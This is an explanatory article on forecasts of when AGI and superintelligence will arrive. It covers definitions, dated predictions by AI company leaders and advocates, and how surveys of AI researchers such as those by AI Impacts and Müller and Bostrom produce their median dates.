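# When human-level AI and superintelligence will arrive: the forecasts, the evidence for them, and whether the arrival would be a "black swan"

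## What is being forecast

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. The two levels that get the most attention are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as humans, and superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Published estimates for AGI range from "it is already here" to the second half of this century or later. Some people refuse to give a date and call the arrival a "black swan", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an event that comes as a surprise, has extreme impact and seems predictable only afterwards.

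Part of that spread is real disagreement about the world, but a good deal of it comes from people using one word for several different events, or treating a forecast's range of possible years as a single year.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, and it has been around for seventy years. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved theorems in symbolic logic. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players alive, in 2016. Each program was useless outside its domain. Because narrow AI already exists, the open forecasts all concern AGI and superintelligence.

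The word "general" was introduced as a contrast to such programs. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* credits it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, around 2007. Generality is separate from skill, though people often confuse the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models could do a bit of everything, but badly. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google built a rating scheme on this distinction, which Salim (2024) summarises in *What is AI superintelligence?*. The scheme grades narrow and general systems separately, from "emerging" through "competent" (as good as the median skilled adult) up to "superhuman". Among narrow systems, Deep Blue gets the second-highest grade and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gets the highest.

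Both scales are continuous, so where to draw a line on them is a choice. Most people draw it at the human level, which is less precise than it sounds. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work. An AI can also be far better than people at one kind and far worse at another.

Definitions of superintelligence also vary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires a system's lead over the best humans to be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The essay *Keep the Future Human* requires a system to outperform collective human expertise, which is harder, since a system could beat every expert individually and still lose to all of them working together. It also reserves "full" AGI for systems that match top experts at essentially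 everything, which other writers would call superintelligence or close to it.

### Where forecasters set the bar

Surveys of AI researchers use the most demanding common definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, also gives a much less demanding definition of HLMI from an older survey, under which a machine need only carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.

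Other forecasters leave out physical work and ask when AI will be able to do a given share of non-physical work, such as 90%, at a stated cost. Todd suggests using most of the economically important tasks that people do remotely, for no more than a skilled human charges. The cost limit matters because an AI that did an accountant's job for ten times an accountant's salary would have the necessary skill but would not replace any accountants.

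OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. It could mean most tasks, hours or wages, and AI could reach those thresholds years apart.

A list of tests removes that vagueness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes "a well-educated adult" as its standard and draws on a century of human intelligence testing. It splits cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and gives each ten points out of a hundred. A score of 100% is AGI. Strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another, so a system that is perfect in nine and scores zero in the tenth gets 90%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Extending that pace gives 100% in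 about 2028, but two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation.

The table lists several thresholds with the dates forecasters have given for them. The figures come from Sarma and colleagues and from two posts by the AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland are forecasters at the project. Metaculus is a public forecasting website.

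| Bar | Forecaster and date of forecast | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | Kokotajlo, November 2023 | 2027 |
| A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | December 2030 |
| AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland, January 2026 | January 2035 |
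| Metaculus's own criteria for AGI | Metaculus users, early 2026 | about 2033 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | AI researchers, 2023 survey | 2047 |
| Machines could carry out every occupation (full automation of labour) | AI researchers, 2023 survey | 2116 |

These rows mix forecasts from different people and different times, so differences in the bar can't explain every gap. Two comparisons come closer to isolating the bar's effect. In the 2023 survey, raising the bar from every task to every occupation moves the forecast 69 years later. In April 2025, Lifland expected a superhuman coder by 2030 and AGI by 2031. The size of the gap depends on what the forecaster expects to happen between one bar and the next, and Lifland expects AI that can code to speed up the development of better AI.

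A shared definition would not end the disagreement either. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same group, on the same model, and use the same definition of AGI, but in January 2026 their forecasts for its arrival were four years apart.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even when forecasters agree on how capable the AI must be, their dates can refer to three different moments, which Sarma and colleagues separate. Capability comes when a system with the required ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build that ability into widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

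In September 2026, OpenAI provided a clear example of a model that existed but that customers could not use. OpenAI said that an internal model, more capable than the GPT-6 Astra it was then releasing, had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that Astra's only role was to formalise and check the proposed proof.

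How long the gaps last is an open question. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but a technology can be widely used before it transforms the economy. Sarma and colleagues write that most forecasting methods aim to predict capability. The dates these methods produce are therefore not predictions of when AI will replace office workers.

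### How to read a forecast

A proper forecast spreads probability over years. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, 11% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 9% in 2030, 8% in 2031 and 30% after 2031, with a 20% chance that it never arrives.

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, though the forecaster thinks it 88% likely that AGI will *not* arrive that year. The median, the point by which the running total of probability reaches 50%, is the end of 2031. The long stretch of probability after the median is the tail, and in a forecast with a fat tail, much of the probability falls on very late dates. In 2021, Lifland put the chance of transformative AI at roughly 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. Quoting only "2060" would omit the one-third chance he gave to its arriving after 2100 or never.

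A conditional date rests on an assumption, often that the event happens at all. If $T$ is the arrival date and $p$ the probability that AGI never comes, the conditional median is the time $t$ at which

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

In the invented forecast, $p$ is 0.2, so the running total only has to reach 40%. It does so in the autumn of 2030, more than a year before the plain median. The difference can be far larger. A forecaster who thinks AGI will probably never come has no median date, but can still give a conditional one, which may make AGI sound imminent. Forecasts can also rest on conditions that are easier to miss. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, largely assume that investment and technical progress continue on their present course.

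Readers easily confuse a forecaster's most likely year with their median, as coverage of *AI 2027* showed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, the group's most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its output with the old most likely year and reported a long delay. The actual delay was smaller. Lifland's median had moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, and counting from 2027 more than doubles that. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and it added a note to the scenario's foreword. In April 2026 it moved its dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, and a later update from AI Futures brought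 its timelines forward slightly more.

### Whether AGI is already here

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). It is hard to know what evidence would count against the claim that AGI, described this way, has arrived.

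Academics have made the case more carefully. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine need not be perfect or universal to have general intelligence, since we credit humans with it and no human knows everything or excels at everything. Their university's account, by Erika Johnson, describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 Chen, Belkin and colleagues placed the best language models at the second tier. By November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, though VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

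Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the arrival of AGI even earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it came with the first language models, because one system could suddenly take on an open-ended range of requests. If AGI only means "not narrow", he is right that it arrived years ago.

The claim fails under stricter definitions. In spring 2026 Todd took OpenAI's definition to mean that employers would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job, and he judged that AI clearly did not meet it. Models still did worse than almost all humans at projects lasting more than a couple of days, at navigating by sight and at dealing with people trying to cheat them. Parts of such a list go out of date quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, the spring's leading models scored under 1%, according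 to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Averaging such scores would hide weaknesses that affect whether a system can do a job. Goertzel, who helped give AGI its name, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster. The survey date of 2047 is for HLMI, which covers physical tasks as well as mental ones, so no language model meets that standard, however good it is at mathematics.

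## Dates given by advocates and company leaders

The shortest timelines mostly come from people who run AI companies or have spent their careers promoting AGI. They usually name a year or a range of years without giving probabilities, which makes their predictions hard to compare with proper forecasts. However, some of these predictions are now old enough to check.

### Who said what, and when

The oldest forecasts in this group are from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, who expects human-level AI in 2029 and vastly superhuman AI in 2045. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* arrived at the 2029 date largely by extrapolating the exponential growth of other technologies, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, and he refined the models for a sequel in 2024.

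Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel were part of the group that came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a book title. Legg gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, the only date here that comes with a probability. He repeated this forecast in autumn 2023, more than ten years after first making it, according to Al-Sibai in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*.

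In 2018, at a conference on human-level AI in Prague, Goertzel said it was "less than ten years" away. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* also records that in the closing session he jokingly gave the date as 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday. In March 2024, he told a summit in Panama that AGI was three to eight years away, most likely in 2029 or 2030, though he said he could be wrong and that AGI might require a quantum computer with a million qubits. By about that autumn, he was saying three to five years, according to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*.

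People give ten years as a forecast often enough to raise doubts about how they choose it. Marek Rosa, who runs the company GoodAI, also gave that figure in Prague, but said he really had no idea and that "anything can happen in ten years".

In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024), the entrepreneur Craig Kaplan gives a timeline for superintelligence rather than AGI. He defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans at any cognitive task. "Estimates range from 2 to 10 years", he wrote in July 2024, adding that nobody was saying 100. He did not calculate the range himself, and it excludes many people's estimates, including those of many AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

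Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has given the most specific dates of any head of a large AI company. In June 2026 he expected AGI around 2030, plus or minus a year, as quoted in InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026). By October he had told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it could come in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

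Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He later pushed his timeline back, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts how well-known forecasters have revised their dates.

Sam Altman of OpenAI doesn't give a year. In an interview with *TIME* in late summer 2026, he said that a year earlier he had not expected a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but added, "Now I think it may happen." On a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold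 and no set date, so it would be hard to show that Altman was early or late.

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year", and that AI as a whole would exceed all humans combined in five years. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI would overtake the whole of human intelligence in about five years, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). On 31 August he posted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Within a month he said that AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

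The table converts the statements into calendar years.

| Who | Date of statement | Event | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005, kept since | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | kept as of 2024 | Vastly superhuman AI | 2045 |
| Legg | before 2013, repeated 2023 | AGI, even odds | by 2028 |
| Goertzel | 2018 | Human-level AI | by 2028 |
| Goertzel | March 2024 | AGI | 2027–2032 |
| Goertzel | about autumn 2024 | AGI | 2027–2029 |
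| Kaplan | July 2024 | Superintelligence | 2026–2034 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI | 2029–2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | end of 2025 |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI exceeds all humans combined | 2029 |
| Musk | July 2026 | AI exceeds all human intelligence | 2031 |

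### Dates that stay put and dates that roll forward

Kurzweil and Legg have not changed their forecasts. Goertzel has barely changed his, which is easy to miss because he gives the number of years remaining instead of a date. His "less than ten years" in 2018 and "three to five years" in 2024 both include 2027 and much of 2028.

A fixed date is easy to test, but it isn't necessarily a good forecast. Legg kept his date while large language models arrived and improved enormously, so either he had already allowed for that much progress or the evidence didn't affect him much. The end of 2028 won't settle whether he was right, because he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is easier to prove wrong, because he gives it as the year.

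In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared Musk's April 2024 forecast with his August 2026 one and concluded that Musk had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and got no answer. The two forecasts aren't identical, since the newer one leaves out physical work but requires superhuman performance. Still, the weaknesses that Todd listed in spring 2026 show that the 2025 forecast was wrong.

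The five-year forecast is the more revealing one. A date that keeps its distance is not always a mistake. Someone who thought that AGI had a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, regardless of what had happened before, would always put even odds about five years ahead, because

$$1 - 0.87^5 \approx 0.5.$$

But that reasoning suits someone who thinks AGI depends on a lucky breakthrough, and Musk bases his argument on a growth trend. In April 2024 he said that the amount of AI hardware was growing tenfold at least every nine months. At that rate, it would have grown a thousandfold in the 27 months between his two five-year forecasts. If he was right about the rate, all that growth still left the date five years away. If he was wrong, his original forecast lost its main support. He could say that he has since set a higher standard, moving from the total of AI's "sentient compute" to everything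 that human intelligence includes, but he has given no measure of either.

Hassabis has moved the other way, bringing his central date forward by more than a year between June and October 2026. FutureSearch found a similar shift among specialist forecasters. Most of those who revised their dates during 2025 made them later, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 made them earlier. One of the forecasters in that second group, writing for FutureSearch, concludes that forecasters who can already tell which way their next revision will go should make it now.

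### The argument from computing power

Kurzweil, Kaplan, Goertzel and Musk all start from exponential growth. Put together, their statements make an argument with four steps:

1. The computing power available for AI grows exponentially.
2. AI becomes more capable as computing power grows, until it reaches the human level.
3. A human-level AI can do AI research, so it builds a smarter AI, which builds one smarter still.
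4. Superintelligence therefore follows AGI within a few years.

Nobody seriously disputes that computing power has grown exponentially. The trouble is that the advocates use wildly different rates. Kaplan cites Moore's law, under which the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, under which the power of AI chips doubles in perhaps one. One doubling a year for ten years gives

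$$2^{10} = 1024,$$

which is where Kaplan gets his claim that language models will be "1,000X more powerful". With Moore's law there are only five doublings in that time, and the answer is 32. Musk's tenfold every nine months, kept up for ten years, gives more than 20 trillion.

Musk's rate has to fall fairly soon, because no one could build 20 trillion times today's hardware. He is counting all the AI hardware in the world, which grows partly because chips get better and partly because companies buy more of them. The buying depends on money, factories and electricity. Altman, one of the largest buyers, has said the build-out is fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. He told *TIME* that he was worried about "the world's compute buildout plans" but not about OpenAI's.

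Kaplan's main mistake is the next step, where he infers ability from computing power. He calculates a thousandfold increase in calculations per second, calls it "a 1,000X improvement", and says it will put an end to models that are mediocre and make things up. To support that claim, he would need to know how much better a system becomes with each doubling of computing power, and he doesn't say.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power removes a tenth of a system's remaining errors. After ten doublings, the system has about a thousand times the computing power and makes $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the errors it made before. If it used to get three steps in a hundred wrong, it now gets about one in a hundred wrong. On a job of fifty steps, its chance of finishing without a mistake rises from about 22% to about 60%, which could be enough to make an impractical system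 useful.

The meaning of "1,000 times more capable" is also unclear. GPT-5 scored 57 on the hundred-point scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, so no system could score even twice as high. Someone with a thousand times as many chips might run a thousand copies of the same system, which would get far more work done without any copy being smarter.

None of this shows that Kaplan's dates are too early. At one doubling a year, chips improved about fivefold between his paper and November 2026. Over the same period, AI went from what he called "typically mediocre" to helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Better chips alone probably don't explain that much progress. Heavier spending and better methods, which Kaplan left out of his calculation, presumably contributed a good deal.

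Neither Kaplan nor Goertzel thinks more computing power is enough. Goertzel says language models won't become AGI by themselves, and wants to combine them with logical reasoning systems and programs that learn by a kind of evolution. Kaplan praises Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, for discouraging researchers from simply adding computing power to the same algorithms. He proposes a network of humans and many AI agents built from existing models. In 2024 he said this approach could deliver safe superintelligence "today", but more than two years later it has not done so.

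Goertzel reasons that an AGI able to inspect its own mind could do engineering at a human or superhuman level, and so could make a smarter AGI. He expects a "radically superhuman" system within a few years of the first human-level one. Kurzweil starts from the same exponential curves but puts sixteen years between the two, so the curves evidently don't determine the length of the gap. Some people now think this self-improvement is close to starting. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research.

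People might also choose to slow the loop down. Altman said in December that he was not very confident that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help) would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it could go. Goertzel mentions that an AGI might hold back its own development out of caution. A date that assumes everyone goes as fast as they can is conditional on that assumption, even if the forecaster doesn't say so.

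Altman has also conceded that AI capabilities take longer to change the world than he used to think. He expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly when it came out in 2023, but in August 2026 he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the interview. He gave himself as an example, saying he still opens his email and copies and pastes by hand even though he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

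### Do these people profit from short dates?

Most of these advocates and company leaders have a stake in the technology they forecast. Marcus accuses Musk of making forecasts that miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction", and accuses technology reporters of repeating them without asking about his record. Kaplan's paper promotes designs on which his company has filed more than 1,800 pages of patent applications and disclosures, and calls them the "most profitable" path to superintelligence. Goertzel cited his own AGI project as one of three pieces of evidence for his 2024 forecast.

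The term "AGI" used to have direct financial consequences for OpenAI because it was a trigger in the company's contract with Microsoft. Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that it no longer did. Siegler took Brockman's remarks about an "AGI era" as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term.

Executives know some things that outsiders don't, which is the usual defense of these dates. OpenAI's staff, for example, could see what their unreleased model did with the Navier–Stokes problem while everyone else had to guess. But a company's unreleased models are typically months ahead of its public ones, and seeing them is much better evidence about next year than about 2030. Inside knowledge of this kind can't explain the oldest dates, since Kurzweil had no unreleased language model to look at in 2005. And when Altman says that he has changed his mind about superintelligence, outsiders can't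 inspect whatever changed it.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything these people say, either. Amodei moved his date later, which would be strange if the date were only a sales pitch. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A cynic can answer that such warnings also attract investors by making the product sound powerful, and a determined cynic could find a similar explanation for every statement I know of by an AI executive.

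Better evidence comes from people who give similar dates without a company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 he put AGI 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043, "without much confidence". Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now warns about what companies like it are building. His January 2026 median for AGI is only a year or two after the dates Hassabis gave in October. Neither man gains from a higher OpenAI or Google share price, though people who warn about AI get more attention when the danger looks close. Both also formed their views partly while working in the industry, so those views aren't fully independent of it.

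## Surveys of AI researchers

Company leaders are a small and unusual part of the AI field. Since 2012, two groups in particular have asked a wider range of researchers when they expect human-level AI. The researchers have mostly given later dates than the leaders, often by decades. The groups also asked for probabilities, which few company leaders give. The main weakness of these surveys is that researchers' answers vary greatly with the wording of the question.

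Researchers used to be much more doubtful. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016) first published some of those 2006 results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own survey. In 2012 and 2013, the two philosophers sent a questionnaire to about 550 people and got 170 responses. They used the less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which only requires matching a typical human at most professions. They asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science in the meantime.

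| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

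Müller and Bostrom summarised the results as even odds of human-level AI "around 2040-2050". The overall median of 2040 strongly reflects the answers of people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave the earliest dates. They may have replied at a higher rate because they cared more about the subject, or because they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted or organised their conferences. Müller had done the same for the philosophy conference, while most of the Greek researchers knew neither of them.

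Respondents could tick "never" instead of choosing a year, and 28 did so for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out, so the 90% date of 2075 describes only the people who thought HLMI would ever become that likely. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% question, so the omission matters much less there.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. It asks researchers about HLMI under the demanding definition, which covers every task, and about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

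The first survey, in 2016, went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two big machine learning conferences. About 21% of them replied, or 352 people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061, and of full automation of labour within about 120 years.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the same people again for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which had 296 respondents. These respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. But Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of HLMI, so comparing their date for it with the earlier one doesn't show a trend.

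AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 with almost the same wording (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. The first write-up of the results gave 2059 for HLMI and later ones give 2060, so the date had barely moved in six years.

In October 2023 AI Impacts widened its sample from two publication venues to six and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

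| AI Impacts survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, even odds | Full automation of labour, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The obvious explanation for the jump is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the last two surveys, though the wider sample may have contributed too. If ChatGPT was the cause, then most researchers changed their forecasts at about the same time as everyone else, and they hadn't expected anything like it so soon, since those who had would have had little reason to change their forecasts.

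Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave a date of 2047 for a much harder target than the one an earlier group, surveyed by Müller and Bostrom, had expected by 2040. Because the targets differ so much, it is misleading to read the later date as a sign that researchers have become slightly more cautious.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so researchers presumably moved their dates earlier again. The answers predate GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so even the newest survey in the series is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

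### How three answers become one date

The 2047 figure is calculated from respondents' answers in three steps. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines each step and reruns the calculation.

First, each researcher's answers give three pairs of a year $t_k$ and a probability $p_k$. Half of the researchers give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

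Second, the analysts turn each person's three points into a full curve, $F_i(t)$, which gives the probability that researcher $i$ would assign to every year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable settings, and choose the settings that make

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \bigl(p_k - F_i(t_k)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. Two settings can match two points exactly but usually not three. In one bad case, a researcher had put the chance at 90% after 150 years and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which is a very different opinion. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points and found that the combined result hardly changed, so this flaw is ugly but mostly harmless.

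Third, the analysts average everyone's probabilities for each year:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

The headline date is the year in which the respondents' average probability, $\bar F(t)$, reaches 50%. The survey averages probabilities because averaging years gives absurd results. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

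The third step hides most of the disagreement. If ten researchers all think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, the combined figure for that year is 50%. If five of them instead put the chance at 95% and the other five put it at 5%, the combined figure is still 50%, even though none of the ten thinks the odds are even and half of them must be badly wrong.

The real answers on full automation of labour look a lot like the second group. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one big cluster of researchers who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near one. Answers on HLMI don't split so neatly, but they are still very spread out. When AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 2030 to 2073, or 7 to 50 years away.

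For this reason Adamczewski argues against quoting a single median year. He prefers to merge the answers on tasks and occupations and give a range, with a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would also report how much researchers disagree: a quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. His own combined median, from the same answers, is 2073, 26 years later than the famous 2047. Most of the difference comes from including the question about occupations, which newspapers and other writers have mostly ignored. He also took the median of the researchers' probabilities, whereas Grace and colleagues took the mean, though he has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement.

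### Why similar questions get such different dates

In 2023, AI Impacts got different forecasts for HLMI depending on how it asked the question. Half the researchers were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, and their median for a 50% chance was 2043. The other half were asked for the probability that HLMI would arrive within a given number of years. They gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years, and reached 50% at 2063. The two questions should produce the same curve, because a person who expects a 50% chance within 20 years can express that in answer to either one. Sarma and colleagues put the usual difference at 10 to 15 years.

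The wording of the question also affects forecasts for ordinary jobs. When AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year by which the likelihood would reach 50%, about 85% of researchers named 2043 or earlier.

A plausible reason is that each version of the question suggests part of the answer. Someone asked to name the year when HLMI becomes 10% likely probably has to accept that it will reach that probability at some point, and small numbers of years come easily to mind. If the question is instead about the chance within ten years, they can write zero, as half of the researchers did when AI Impacts asked about full automation of labour in that form.

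The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is far bigger, at 69 years, and harder to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI.

For full automation of labour, AI Impacts asked when machines "could be built" to do the work, not when businesses would deploy them. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires deployment, but slow adoption isn't a good explanation given that wording. AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is the point, such as serving on a jury, so those jobs don't explain the gap either.

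The more likely explanation is that the two phrases make people think of different things. "Every task" probably reminds AI researchers of benchmarks, which AI has been mastering quickly, while "every occupation" is more likely to remind them of surgeons and plumbers. Respondents also reached the occupation question after estimating when several particular jobs would be automated and thinking of one that would be among the last, so they already had a hard case in mind.

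If this is right, most researchers don't have a considered date for human-level AI in mind. They work one out when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, and would have given a different date if asked a different question. Merging the two answers, as Adamczewski does, gives a fairer picture of what researchers told AI Impacts, but it can't remove the contradiction between them. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions in 2022 and 2023, so any bias from the wording was present both times. The thirteen-year shift is therefore better evidence than the year 2047, but it is evidence of how researchers' expectations changed, which is only loosely connected to when HLMI will arrive.

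### From human level to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines would go on to greatly outperform every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. So these researchers mostly expected superintelligence to follow HLMI, but not within the few years that Goertzel suggests.

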